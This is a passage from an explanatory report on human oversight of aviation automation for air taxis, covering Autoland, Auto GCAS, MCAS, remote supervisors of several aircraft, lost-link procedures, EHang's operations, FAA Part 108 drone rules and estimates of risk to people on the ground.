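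Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the airplane, says the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system could only be fully on or fully off. The company says they watched the system throughout and were ready to take over.

The decision was reasonable if they could have recognized a malfunction in time, but they had little to help them do so. The flight manual only outlines Autoland and doesn't mention that the system can't abandon a landing. The Air Current found no clear evidence that any company trains pilots to supervise Autoland.

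The pilots' part in the activation is also unclear. According to the FAA's overview, Autoland checks for a response from the pilot after an emergency descent and starts only if the pilot does not respond. Buffalo River has not explained whether the pilots missed this check or chose not to respond. The manual limits Autoland's use to cases of incapacitation, although the FAA accepts partial incapacitation and a pilot in command may depart from the rules in an emergency.

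A reader's comment under Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* criticizes the route. The commenter calculates that the airplane stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while crossing the mountains without cabin pressure, although lower ground lay to the west. This is not an official finding, but it raises a fair question about whether the software should choose a different airport for a pressure failure than for a heart attack.

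The FAA opened an investigation. So did the NTSB, according to the headline of AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither appears to have published its findings. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation in October.

One success proves that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in ice and over mountains, but provides very little evidence about how often it fails. Statistically, it is compatible with any success rate above about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one activation in 100 fails, Garmin would need 299 successes in a row. Most of the evidence that Autoland is reliable therefore has to come from its tests and from engineers' analysis of how it could fail.

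Garmin had assumed that nobody capable would be flying when Autoland took over, but capable pilots were flying before this landing, the system's first use. The Air Current argues that if the airplane had crashed, investigators would almost certainly have faulted the pilots for relying on Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, intervenes much later and for much less time. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots were distracted or disoriented, and others had passed out in a hard turn.

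The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

The approximate height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is:

height lost = speed² ÷ (g × (load factor − 1)) × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

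A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 257 metres per second (500 knots) loses about 225 metres in a pull-up at a load factor of 5, plus whatever it loses while rolling level. Each second of delay adds almost 130 metres. A gentler pull-up at a load factor of 2 would take about 900 metres, so the software would have to step in much earlier and would interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control.

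The designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. First, the system must not create a new danger, such as by pulling up on the basis of bad data. Second, it must not disturb the mission. This ranks above preventing a crash because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a pilot who keeps getting unwanted pull-ups will want to switch the system off.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company's head in Israel gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An Air Force Research Laboratory page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. The laboratory estimates on the same page that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions.

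The builder and the customer counted the saves themselves, and they do not compare them with any crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. Still, the saves are fairly convincing because the system activates so late. If it intervened ten seconds earlier, many "saves" would be cases in which the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

This design could not be used in an air taxi without changes. Passengers may not be belted in tightly, and the aircraft approaches buildings and the ground on every landing, so the software would need data on the intended landing pad. But an air taxi has no reason to dive at the ground, and early intervention would have little downside. Designers could therefore give more weight to avoiding the collision and less to staying out of the operator's way.

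Auto GCAS also returns control within seconds. In one case, a student pilot who had passed out regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and helped pull the aircraft up. If an air taxi operator stayed unconscious, the software would also have to land the aircraft.

### When the autopilot lets go

Handing control to a person is harder, and it is safe only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

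The time available to respond depends on the aircraft and the failure, but the time an operator needs varies a great deal from person to person. Designers therefore have to allow for a slow response rather than an average one. If half of all operators need more than 8 seconds, a design that allows 8 seconds will fail half the time.

A crash in Alaska in February 2025 shows how automation can hand control back to the pilot at a bad moment. A Bering Air commuter flight, a Cessna Caravan, was carrying nine passengers and one pilot to Nome. According to the NTSB's conclusions, reported in *Flying too slow while overloaded in icy conditions* (Cooper, 2026), the airplane met worse icing than forecast. At almost the same time, the airport closed its runways for 10 to 15 minutes to remove ice, and a controller suggested slowing down. The pilot was probably busy with the ice protection system and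 let the speed drop too far. The autopilot disengaged, he did not speed up, and the airplane stalled and crashed, killing all ten people on board.

The NTSB blamed the crash on low speed and on loading about 1,000 pounds over the limit for icing conditions. Although it did not describe the crash as a failed handover, the autopilot had been flying while the pilot attended to something else, and it disconnected when the airplane was already dangerously slow. The pilot had about 2,500 flying hours, more than 1,000 of them in this type of aircraft.

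Like many air taxi flights, this was a short trip with one pilot and a blocked landing site. Envelope protection might have prevented the stall by lowering the nose or adding power. An earlier warning might also have helped if it had drawn the pilot's attention away from the ice.

### Four seconds in the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilot response time. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

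If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in level flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and start to correct it within four seconds. They could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, and stop it for good by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Because Boeing assumed a prompt response, it rated the failure as less dangerous, which helped to make a single sensor acceptable.

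Pilots were formally able to override MCAS, but Boeing left it out of the flight manual, so few of them knew it existed. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the crew got alerts about speed and altitude. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then gave control to the first officer, and the airplane dived into the sea. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 cut power to the tail's motor, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

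The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement, but not to the sensor failure that would cause one, so the pilots never faced the other alerts that failure would set off at the same time. Congressional investigators later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

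The assumption matters because the safety calculation includes the pilot's response. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 1.2 million hours a year, which gives 12 failures a year. Nobody dies if every crew responds in time, but if one crew in ten does not, there are an average of 1.2 crashes a year.

A crew can survive this failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, the crew had the same fault, cut power to the motor and landed at their destination. They had time to work out a response, but they also had a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and a safety case can't count on an extra pilot being there.

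Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and acted only once per event, and so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA required pilots to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. The redesign reduces the number of failures and the skill needed to survive one. An air taxi company that wants to cut training would have to rely mainly on design changes like these. If it still counts on the operator to respond, it should measure how long people with the planned training take to respond when every alert goes off at once.

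### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such assumptions tend to fail. Her paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about factories and power plants, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator is then supposed to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

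Monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails are both hard to do well. After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Their manual skills fade without use. They also lose track of the current situation, because someone who is only watching a process has to reconstruct what the person controlling it would already know. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

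Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Air taxi companies hope for almost the opposite. The 747 pilots in the NASA experiment could still fly by hand but often lost track of the flight, which fits her account well.

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that Bainbridge's problem comes from automating only part of a function. If the software handles every failure of a function, as automatic engine control does, the operator has nothing left to do for that function and needs no practice at it. Dietrich told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it removes the errors that occur when people and machines share one.

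The reply is convincing for a function with clear limits, such as Auto GCAS, which requires no practice from the pilot, but much less so for a whole flight. Autoland automates everything from the emergency until the aircraft is parked, yet the two King Air pilots still had to decide whether to leave it on and then monitor a system they could not adjust. Controllers took over some of the pilot's work, because they had to clear traffic that the system could not detect.

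Full automation also makes the designer's mistakes more important. Bainbridge warned that these could be a major source of trouble, and MCAS is an example. She noted that some industrial processes can shut down automatically, so the operator can investigate once everything has stopped. An aircraft can't shut down in flight. A winged air taxi with healthy batteries can circle for a few minutes while someone investigates, but one hovering on a low battery can't.

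### A pilot and software as a verified team

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that a pilot and a software copilot would work together safely. They simulated the AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and gave the pilot the final say in every decision.

In one scenario, tall buildings interfere with satellite navigation. The software compares three position sensors, treats one as unreliable if it matches neither of the others, and tells the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. In the other, a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot notices it and abandons the landing. The software then proposes another site and explains why, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

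Formal verification checks a model of a system against a precise requirement in every state the model can reach, so it can find faults that a limited number of test flights would miss. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first wrote down what they expected of the software and the pilot, then proved that if both behaved as expected, the team would meet nine requirements. Next, they translated the copilot's rules into a form that another program could check, and ran 24 checks on the sensor scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing.

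The work uncovered nine errors, some of which would have mattered in flight. The copilot did not check that the sensor it recommended was reliable, and it missed the pilot's choice of a new landing site. Two of the errors were in the translation, not in the copilot's design. The copilot also didn't fully match the model of the team, so the proofs about the team do not apply exactly to the copilot.

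The proof depends on the pilot answering every alert about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work, and gave high workload as one reason a pilot might not answer. The pilot could also be unconscious. The designers can enforce some of what they expect of the pilot, but they can't make a startled pilot answer an alert. For instance, the display can disable the command to abandon a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

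The requirements also put the pilot's authority ahead of the aircraft's safety. If the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the aircraft must keep using it, so the software can meet the requirement while the aircraft navigates by a false position. Deferring to the pilot may be acceptable when an experienced pilot has seen something the software missed. A lightly trained operator has less basis for disagreeing, so it would be safer to ask for a second confirmation or to let two agreeing sensors override the operator.

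### When the only pilot falls ill

An air taxi with one pilot has nobody else on board who can land it. European medical rules have long used a limit of about 1% a year for an airline pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation, on the understanding that a second pilot can take over. Spread over all the hours in a year, that is roughly one event per million hours. If lone air taxi pilots had the same risk and flew a combined 2 million hours a year, about two would be incapacitated in flight each year.

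NASA has begun to work on what should happen when an air taxi's pilot becomes incapacitated in flight. Ghatas, Samani and colleagues (2023), in *Pilots’ Perspectives on Urban Air Mobility Safety Challenges and Potential Solutions*, asked helicopter and light-airplane pilots about this situation to find gaps in current practice and work out what information the pilot on board needs to exchange with others. The study is groundwork for a procedure, and it depends on the opinions of people who fly other aircraft.

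A full procedure would have to confirm that the pilot is incapacitated, put the software in control, choose a site, clear the airspace and the pad, and send medical help. Autoland does much of this for airplanes, but some of its methods would work less well in an air taxi. Erratic flying is one sign that a pilot is ill, but an eVTOL with automatic stabilization may fly smoothly after its pilot has collapsed. Long inactivity is also an unreliable sign, because a pilot with simplified controls may have nothing to do for minutes at a time, and the whole flight may last only 20 minutes.

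The designer could have the pilot answer a prompt at short intervals, which would be a nuisance but would detect unconsciousness quickly. It would not detect a pilot who is confused after a mild stroke but still presses the button. Passengers might notice that sooner, so they need an emergency button of their own. The operating company would have to accept that a frightened passenger will sometimes press it when the pilot is well. The pilot should be able to cancel these false alarms, but an impaired pilot could then cancel a valid one. A supervisor on the ground could help decide whether the pilot is fit to fly, provided the data link is working.

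Manufacturers had proposed that one airliner pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other rested, and that airliners might later fly with a single pilot throughout. The European regulator EASA studied these ideas and concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, there was not enough evidence that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise is as safe as having two. Flying with one pilot throughout is more demanding. The main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue and grogginess after sleep, the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes, and workload when something goes wrong. EASA called for more research on cockpit technology that could help.

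The conclusion does not transfer directly to air taxis. On an airliner, a pilot who has just woken up may have to handle a complex aircraft carrying hundreds of people on a ten-hour flight. An air taxi carries a few people for minutes, so sleep during the flight is not an issue. EASA also asked whether one pilot is as safe as two, but air taxis start with one pilot and have no two-pilot safety record to match.

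Of the concerns about airliners with one pilot at the controls, incapacitation applies most fully to air taxis. If an airliner pilot collapses in the cruise, the resting pilot can return to the cockpit, usually with plenty of height and fuel to spare. An air taxi pilot may collapse while hovering 100 metres above a roof with two minutes of energy left. Automatic landing would have to be ready from takeoff and work even if no one on board understood what it was doing.

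## Remote pilots and supervisors of several aircraft

Moving the pilot to the ground removes the worst problem of having only one pilot on board, because a colleague can take over at the same desk if the remote pilot falls ill. It also frees a seat and lets one person supervise several aircraft. But everything that person does depends on a data link that can be slow or fail.

### The view from the ground station

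A remote pilot works at a ground station, usually a desk with several screens that show the aircraft's position, route, speed and height, the state of its batteries and motors, camera pictures, and alerts. Depending on the design, the remote pilot may steer with a stick or enter new headings and heights for the autopilot. A supervisor, who gives only high-level commands, needs fewer controls. Boeing and Wisk, in their *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), call this person a multi-vehicle supervisor.

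A pilot on board can feel a vibration, hear a motor change pitch, smell smoke or see another aircraft to one side. A remote pilot gets only what a sensor measures and the link transmits. Designers can add smoke detectors, microphones and vibration sensors, but they have to predict which cues will matter.

Bodily cues can also mislead pilots. In cloud, the inner ear may make a turning aircraft feel level, and many pilots become disoriented and lose control this way. A remote pilot doesn't have that problem and can't be overcome by smoke or a loss of cabin pressure. The ground station also has room for a second person to read a checklist or call a hospital.

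### Delay

A satellite link has an unavoidable delay. Satellites that stay above one point on the equator orbit about 35,800 kilometres up. A camera picture sent through one of these satellites takes about 0.24 seconds to reach the ground, and the pilot's response takes another 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft. Video compression and other processing can raise the total to a second or more.

That delay is too long for hovering by hand. By the time the pilot sees the aircraft drift and corrects it, the drift has changed, so the correction is often too large and the next one has to undo it. The US Air Force dealt with the delay on its Predator drones by splitting each flight between two crews. One crew near the runway took off and landed using a direct radio link, and another, often thousands of kilometres away, flew the rest by satellite.

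An air taxi company can use radio masts or mobile phone networks in the city, which are usually much faster. But buildings block signals, and phone companies aim most of their antennas at people on the ground. The delay may also vary from moment to moment, which is harder for a pilot to adapt to than a constant delay.

Delay matters much less when the remote pilot sends only high-level commands. If an order to divert arrives one second late, an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second has gone 50 metres too far, which rarely matters. This is a good reason to leave stabilization and landing to computers on the aircraft, but high-level commands do not help when the link fails altogether.

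### Other aircraft and controllers

US rules require pilots to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. An aircraft without a pilot on board needs a detect-and-avoid system to do this. The simplest kind receives ADS-B Out, a radio signal that many aircraft use to broadcast their position. Some light aircraft do not transmit it, so the system also needs radar or cameras.

Suppose an airplane without a transmitter approaches an air taxi head-on, each flying at 60 metres per second, and the air taxi's radar detects it 3 kilometres away. They would meet in 25 seconds. A remote pilot who takes 15 seconds to notice the alert, judge it and send a command leaves 10 seconds for the turn. Software on board could start the turn almost at once, even if the link had failed.

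The remote pilot can talk to air traffic controllers by sending voice over the data link to the aircraft's radio. Other pilots on the frequency hear the conversation, but the link's delay makes people talk over each other. A telephone line from the ground station to the controller keeps working if the link fails, but other pilots may not hear the conversation. A supervisor of three aircraft has to answer to three call signs, possibly on different frequencies, and might give one aircraft an instruction meant for another.

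### A lost link, step by step

Suppose an air taxi with four passengers and no pilot on board is six minutes from a vertiport when its data link fails.

| Time | Aircraft | Remote pilot | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops receiving messages; stays on its route | Sees the display freeze at the last known position | Still sees the aircraft on radar |
| 3 s | Tries its backup radio | Checks whether the ground station is at fault | |
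| 10 s | Declares a lost link and starts its lost-link plan; changes its transponder code to 7400, the US code for this event | Telephones the controller and confirms the plan | Sees the code and moves other traffic |
| 1 min | Continues to the vertiport | Asks the vertiport to keep a pad clear | Watches for any departure from the plan |
| 6 min | Checks the pad with its own sensors and lands | Gets confirmation from vertiport staff | Reopens the airspace |

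The 10-second wait is a compromise. With a much shorter wait, every brief dropout would count as a lost link, but a longer one would leave controllers unsure what the aircraft will do. If the link returns during the flight, the aircraft should keep to its plan until the remote pilot has checked its state and accepted control. Otherwise an intermittent fault could cause several handovers in a minute.

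Controllers depend on the aircraft following the plan. If a battery pack begins to overheat three minutes after the link fails, the vertiport may no longer be the best place to land, and the remote pilot cannot see the temperature or send a command. The aircraft has to diagnose the fault, choose a site, fly there and land without help. If its radio still works, it can announce the change in a synthetic voice, as Garmin Autoland does, but there may be no way to tell it that the runway it has chosen is closed.

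How much this case matters depends on how often the two failures coincide. Suppose an aircraft loses its link once in 1,000 flight hours and flies without it for 10 minutes each time. If other contingencies also occur once in 1,000 hours and have separate causes, one will begin during a lost link about once in 6 million hours. A fleet flying 2 million hours a year would have one such case every three years. Software that mishandled one in 100 of these cases would fail in this way once in 600 million hours.

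A lost link and a second failure may share a cause. An electrical fault could disable both the radio and a motor controller, and a storm could block the signal while it drains the battery. If one lost link in 100 shares its cause with a second failure, the same fleet would have 20 double failures a year. The same software would then fail once in 10 million hours, or about every five years.

The operating company therefore can't treat the remote pilot as the only protection against a serious failure. In this example the link works for all but one in every 6,000 flight hours, so a remote pilot could still help in nearly every contingency unrelated to the link. But the aircraft has to be able to land safely without that help.

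### What drone accidents teach

A similar double failure destroyed a Predator B, a large military-type drone that US border officials were using for surveillance, near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. According to the NTSB, the pilot's console locked up, so he moved control to the neighbouring console, which normally worked the camera. The lever that had controlled the camera's iris on that console controlled the engine after the switch. He did not follow the checklist, which called for matching the levers first, and the lever's position cut off the fuel.

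The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter to start the drone's lost-link plan, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. The plan depended on the rest of the drone working, but without engine power the drone could not climb, and it crashed.

The accident also shows that a handover between two ground stations can be as dangerous as one between software and a pilot. An air taxi company would make such handovers often, at every shift change and whenever a busy supervisor passed an aircraft to a colleague. The receiving station should automatically check that its settings match the aircraft's before taking control.

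Kevin Williams, an FAA researcher, compared several military drones in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). Human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the type of drone. He concluded that an analysis of the controls and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents. These were early designs, and many needed more manual flying than an air taxi would, so the percentages are a poor forecast for air taxis. But the large differences between types suggest that ground station design matters a great deal.

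### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use a simple estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = (time an aircraft can be left alone ÷ time needed per intervention) + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 10 minutes without attention and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can attend to five others before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise six aircraft (a fan-out of 6).

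This is an upper limit, because a supervisor with six such aircraft would be busy all the time. It also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to work out what is happening after switching from another aircraft. If that takes 1 minute, and an aircraft waits another minute on average before the supervisor gets to it, each intervention effectively takes 4 minutes. The fan-out drops to 3.5, so the supervisor can manage three aircraft.

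Fan-out also depends on what goes wrong. After a serious failure, an aircraft might be safe on its own for only 1 minute and need 4 minutes of attention. The fan-out is then 1.25, so one person can handle only one aircraft. A company that bases its staffing on normal flights would have too few people to handle serious failures.

Interventions do not arrive at even intervals either. Suppose each aircraft independently needs help 5% of the time. The chance that at least two of *n* aircraft need help at the same moment is:

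1 − 0.95ⁿ − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that no aircraft needs help, and the third is the chance that exactly one does.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance that at least two need help at once | Time in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.5 minutes |
| 10 | 8.6% | 41 minutes |
| 20 | 26% | 2 hours 7 minutes |

If each aircraft needs help 5% of the time, the fan-out is 20. Yet a supervisor with 20 aircraft would have two or more needing help at once for a quarter of the shift. Whether that is dangerous depends on how long an aircraft can wait. An aircraft that needs approval for a different cruising height can wait several minutes, but the aircraft with a failed rotor above a closed pad had 25 seconds.

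Companies can reduce the overlap by letting supervisors share their aircraft. Suppose ten supervisors have three aircraft each. At any moment there is a 7% chance that at least one of them has two or more aircraft needing help. If any free supervisor can take any of the 30 aircraft, an aircraft has to wait only when 11 or more need help at once, and the chance of that is about 1 in 9 million. But a supervisor who takes over someone else's aircraft has not been following that flight and needs time to catch up.

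A supervisor can also have too few problems to handle. With three such aircraft, the supervisor is busy for about 15% of the shift and spends the rest watching screens on which little happens, a task Bainbridge warned that people do badly.

### When several aircraft need help together

These calculations assume that each aircraft's problems have separate causes, but a thunderstorm, a closed vertiport or a network fault can affect the whole group. Suppose such events make every aircraft need help at once 1% of the time, while each aircraft still needs help 5% of the time in total.

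| Chance at any moment | Three aircraft | Ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| At least two need help, separate causes | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| At least two need help, with the shared event | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| All need help, separate causes | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| All need help, with the shared event | 1% | 1% |

With ten aircraft, shared causes make overlaps slightly less common because more of the problems occur at the same time. But all ten aircraft then need the supervisor's help at once for an average of nearly five minutes per shift, which would practically never happen if the causes were separate.

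Suppose a vertiport closes while six of a supervisor's aircraft are heading there, and the supervisor needs two minutes to arrange each new route. The last aircraft waits ten minutes for its turn. If it circles at 0.05 kWh per second, it uses 30 kWh in that time. The air taxi in the earlier battery example had only 33 kWh in total. Sharing aircraft among supervisors helps less here, because a storm that affects one supervisor's aircraft probably affects the others' too.

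The aircraft could instead divert on their own unless the supervisor objects, or the supervisor could send one command to the whole group. Either method would be faster, but it would still need a way to keep all six aircraft from diverting to the same pad.

A network fault leaves the supervisor unable to command any of the aircraft, and every aircraft begins its lost-link plan. Controllers then have to clear a path for several unresponsive aircraft, and the supervisor has to telephone the controllers about each one. A second ground station on a separate network and power supply would make this less likely.

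### Wisk and NASA's simulation

In July 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), published by AVweb, reported that Wisk and NASA had completed a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three self-flying aircraft. The simulation connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to a NASA control-tower simulator. The aircraft flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in the San Francisco Bay Area, alongside conventional traffic. They flew under instrument flight rules, the procedures that let aircraft fly in cloud, and controllers treated them much like other flights today.

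The supervisors spoke directly to the controllers in normal flight and in contingencies that Wisk and NASA had devised. The researchers measured how long the supervisors took to respond to messages, how much their tasks were delayed and how well they knew what was going on. They also measured workload with two questionnaires. The NASA Task Load Index has separate ratings for demands such as mental effort and time pressure, and the Bedford scale rates how much spare capacity a person had left.

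These measurements are sensible because a supervisor can complete every task and still have no capacity for another problem. However, Ryan reports no results and does not say how many supervisors took part. The exercise therefore shows that the two organizations can connect a supervisor, three simulated aircraft and working controllers, but it does not yet show that the arrangement is safe.

It would be most useful to know how supervisors cope when two aircraft have contingencies at once. With the illustrative 5% figure, contingencies would overlap by chance for less than a minute in a two-hour session, so researchers would have to plan the overlap. They would also need to include an event that affects every aircraft, such as the closure of San Martin Airport while all three are flying there.

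NASA is studying the arrangement partly because demand for cargo flights is growing. Cargo would be an easier place to start because a mistake would not endanger passengers, although it could still harm people on the ground.

### What a supervisor has to learn

A supervisor needs little manual flying skill but has to learn tasks that ordinary pilot courses barely cover. These include recognizing old data on a frozen display, predicting what an aircraft will do after it loses its link, deciding which of two aircraft to help first, and handing one to a colleague without losing important information. The supervisor also has to talk to controllers as a pilot would. Training one person on one aircraft at a time would leave out most of these tasks.

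In May 2026, China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, issued training requirements for remote pilots of large civil unmanned aircraft. EHang, which makes the pilotless EH216-S, says the requirements provide the framework for training that aircraft's ground crew. The company has assembled instructors, training aircraft and practice sites.

### EHang's pilotless aircraft in China

The EH216-S has 16 rotors, two seats and no pilot controls. The CAAC has approved its design, production and airworthiness. In March 2025 the CAAC issued the first two air operator certificates for carrying people in the aircraft. One went to an EHang company in Guangzhou and the other to Hey Airlines, which EHang set up with a state body in Hefei.

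The approval covers much less than a city air taxi service. According to Webull's summary, *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026), the aircraft may fly only by day and over sparsely populated areas. It must also stay in segregated, uncontrolled airspace, where it is kept apart from other traffic and does not take instructions from controllers. These limits remove several of the hardest parts of a remote pilot's job.

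The first planned service is also simple. According to MarketBeat, an EHang executive described sightseeing flights that carry one passenger and return to where they started. The company has since begun internal trials of a route between two points in Guangzhou.

Reports conflict on whether passengers already pay for pilotless flights. In *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, Moran (2026) wrote in July that sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were on sale in two Chinese cities. On 10 August, EHang described the EH216-S as "now commercially operated" under its Chinese certificates in *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026).

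In its financial results of 25 August, however, EHang (2026) described 17 months of "trial operations" at Guangzhou and Hefei and discussed commercial operations as still to come. When a Chinese business reporter visited the Hefei site in July, people could book a flight experience there, but the authorities had not approved ticket sales to the public, according to 吴 (2026) in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*.

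The results and the visit are better evidence than the standard company description at the end of a press release. They also show that EHang has the certificates it needs to fly passengers but, as of August, still needed a final approval to sell tickets in Hefei. In late November, *EHang Aktie*, a German article for investors, described regular paid service in China as slower than hoped.

In March, EHang (2026) had expected commercial operations to start that month, but it later withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The company attributes the delay mainly to the authorities, rather than to its own aircraft. It says they became more cautious about low-altitude flying in general after a light-sport aircraft with a pilot on board had a major accident in China in late June. EHang has an interest in blaming an accident that did not involve its aircraft.

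The trial flights still provide experience that no US company has. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang has made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. That averages about ten a day over the trial period, fewer than the 12 to 15 that EHang says a single aircraft can make with a new battery-cooling vehicle. The site has therefore not yet been busy enough to provide much evidence about supervising many aircraft at once.

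### Remote flights in the United States in 2026

Three companies tested self-flying aircraft under the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program in 2026. Only one flew with nobody on board.

| Company and aircraft | Flight | Person on the ground | Safety pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby, Cessna Grand Caravan | Coast-to-coast tour | Monitored the flights | Yes |
| Reliable Robotics, Cessna Caravan | Flights at Albuquerque | Remote pilot in California | Yes |
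| Elroy Air, Chaparral | Cargo demonstrations in Louisiana | The helicopter company Bristow ran the flights | No |

Elroy Air's Chaparral is a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically. It made the program's first uncrewed flights in late August. According to AIN, Elroy Air is the only one of the three companies to test its automation on an eVTOL.

The Joby and Reliable Robotics flights test the link, the ground station and coordination with controllers over long distances, with a safety pilot as backup. Elroy Air flew without a safety pilot, but also without passengers. None of the three has flown passengers in an eVTOL without a pilot on board, which a remotely supervised air taxi service would do every day.

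### The FAA's proposed rule for drones

The FAA has proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the sight of the person in charge, such as package deliveries and power line inspections. The rules exclude passenger flights, so an air taxi company could not use them to remove its pilots, but they show how the FAA might regulate people who oversee automated aircraft.

Today, the person flying a commercial drone in the United States normally needs a remote pilot certificate. Part 108 would put more of the responsibility on the company and define two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and a flight coordinator would oversee flights as they happen and intervene if necessary. The flight coordinator is therefore closer to what air taxi developers mean by a supervisor. Neither role would require a pilot certificate from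 the FAA.

This approach suits small automated drones, whose flight coordinators would have little need for traditional piloting skills. It would be harder to justify for an aircraft with passengers, because the pilot's certificate is the FAA's main check that the person in charge can handle a failure. Without it, the FAA would have to rely on its approval of the aircraft and its oversight of the company's training.

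The proposal also sorts the ground below into five categories by population density, with Category 5 the densest, and sets stricter conditions over more crowded areas. An air taxi crossing a city centre would spend much of its trip over areas where the FAA proposes the strictest conditions even for drones.

Air taxis would also share airspace with these drones. Part 108 would generally give drones the right of way over aircraft with people on board, which reverses the usual rule. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists four exceptions. A drone would have to give way to an aircraft that is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over a Category 5 area.

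An air taxi that broadcasts its position would therefore keep its right of way almost everywhere. If its transmitter failed outside the other three situations, it would have to avoid small drones that are hard to see. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and aircraft with pilots.

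The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and in early 2026 reopened it for comments on right of way and detect-and-avoid systems. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. On 3 December the White House office that checks federal regulations was still reviewing the rule, as it had been since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

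## Risk to people on the ground

To compare landing sites, an automatic contingency manager needs an estimate of how many people on the ground a crash at each one would hurt. Regulators and operating companies need a similar estimate for every route, long before anything fails.

### The casualty formula

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected casualties per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × impact area × people per unit area × chance of injury for each person there

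The impact area is the ground that the aircraft and its wreckage sweep across. The last factor accounts for shelter, such as a roof or a parked truck, that protects some of the people in that area.

As an illustration, suppose an air taxi crashes once per million flight hours and sweeps across 200 square metres. The city below has 5,000 people per square kilometre, and each person in the impact area has a 30% chance of injury:

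0.000001 × 0.0002 km² × 5,000 per km² × 0.3 = 0.0000003

That is 3 casualties per 10 million flight hours. Most of these crashes would hurt nobody on the ground, but one that hit a bus stop might hurt ten people.

The next table uses the same crash rate and impact area but varies the place and time of day. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Place and time | People per km² | Chance of injury | Casualties per 10 million hours |
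|---|---|---|---|
| City average | 5,000 | 0.3 | 3 |
| River | 200 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
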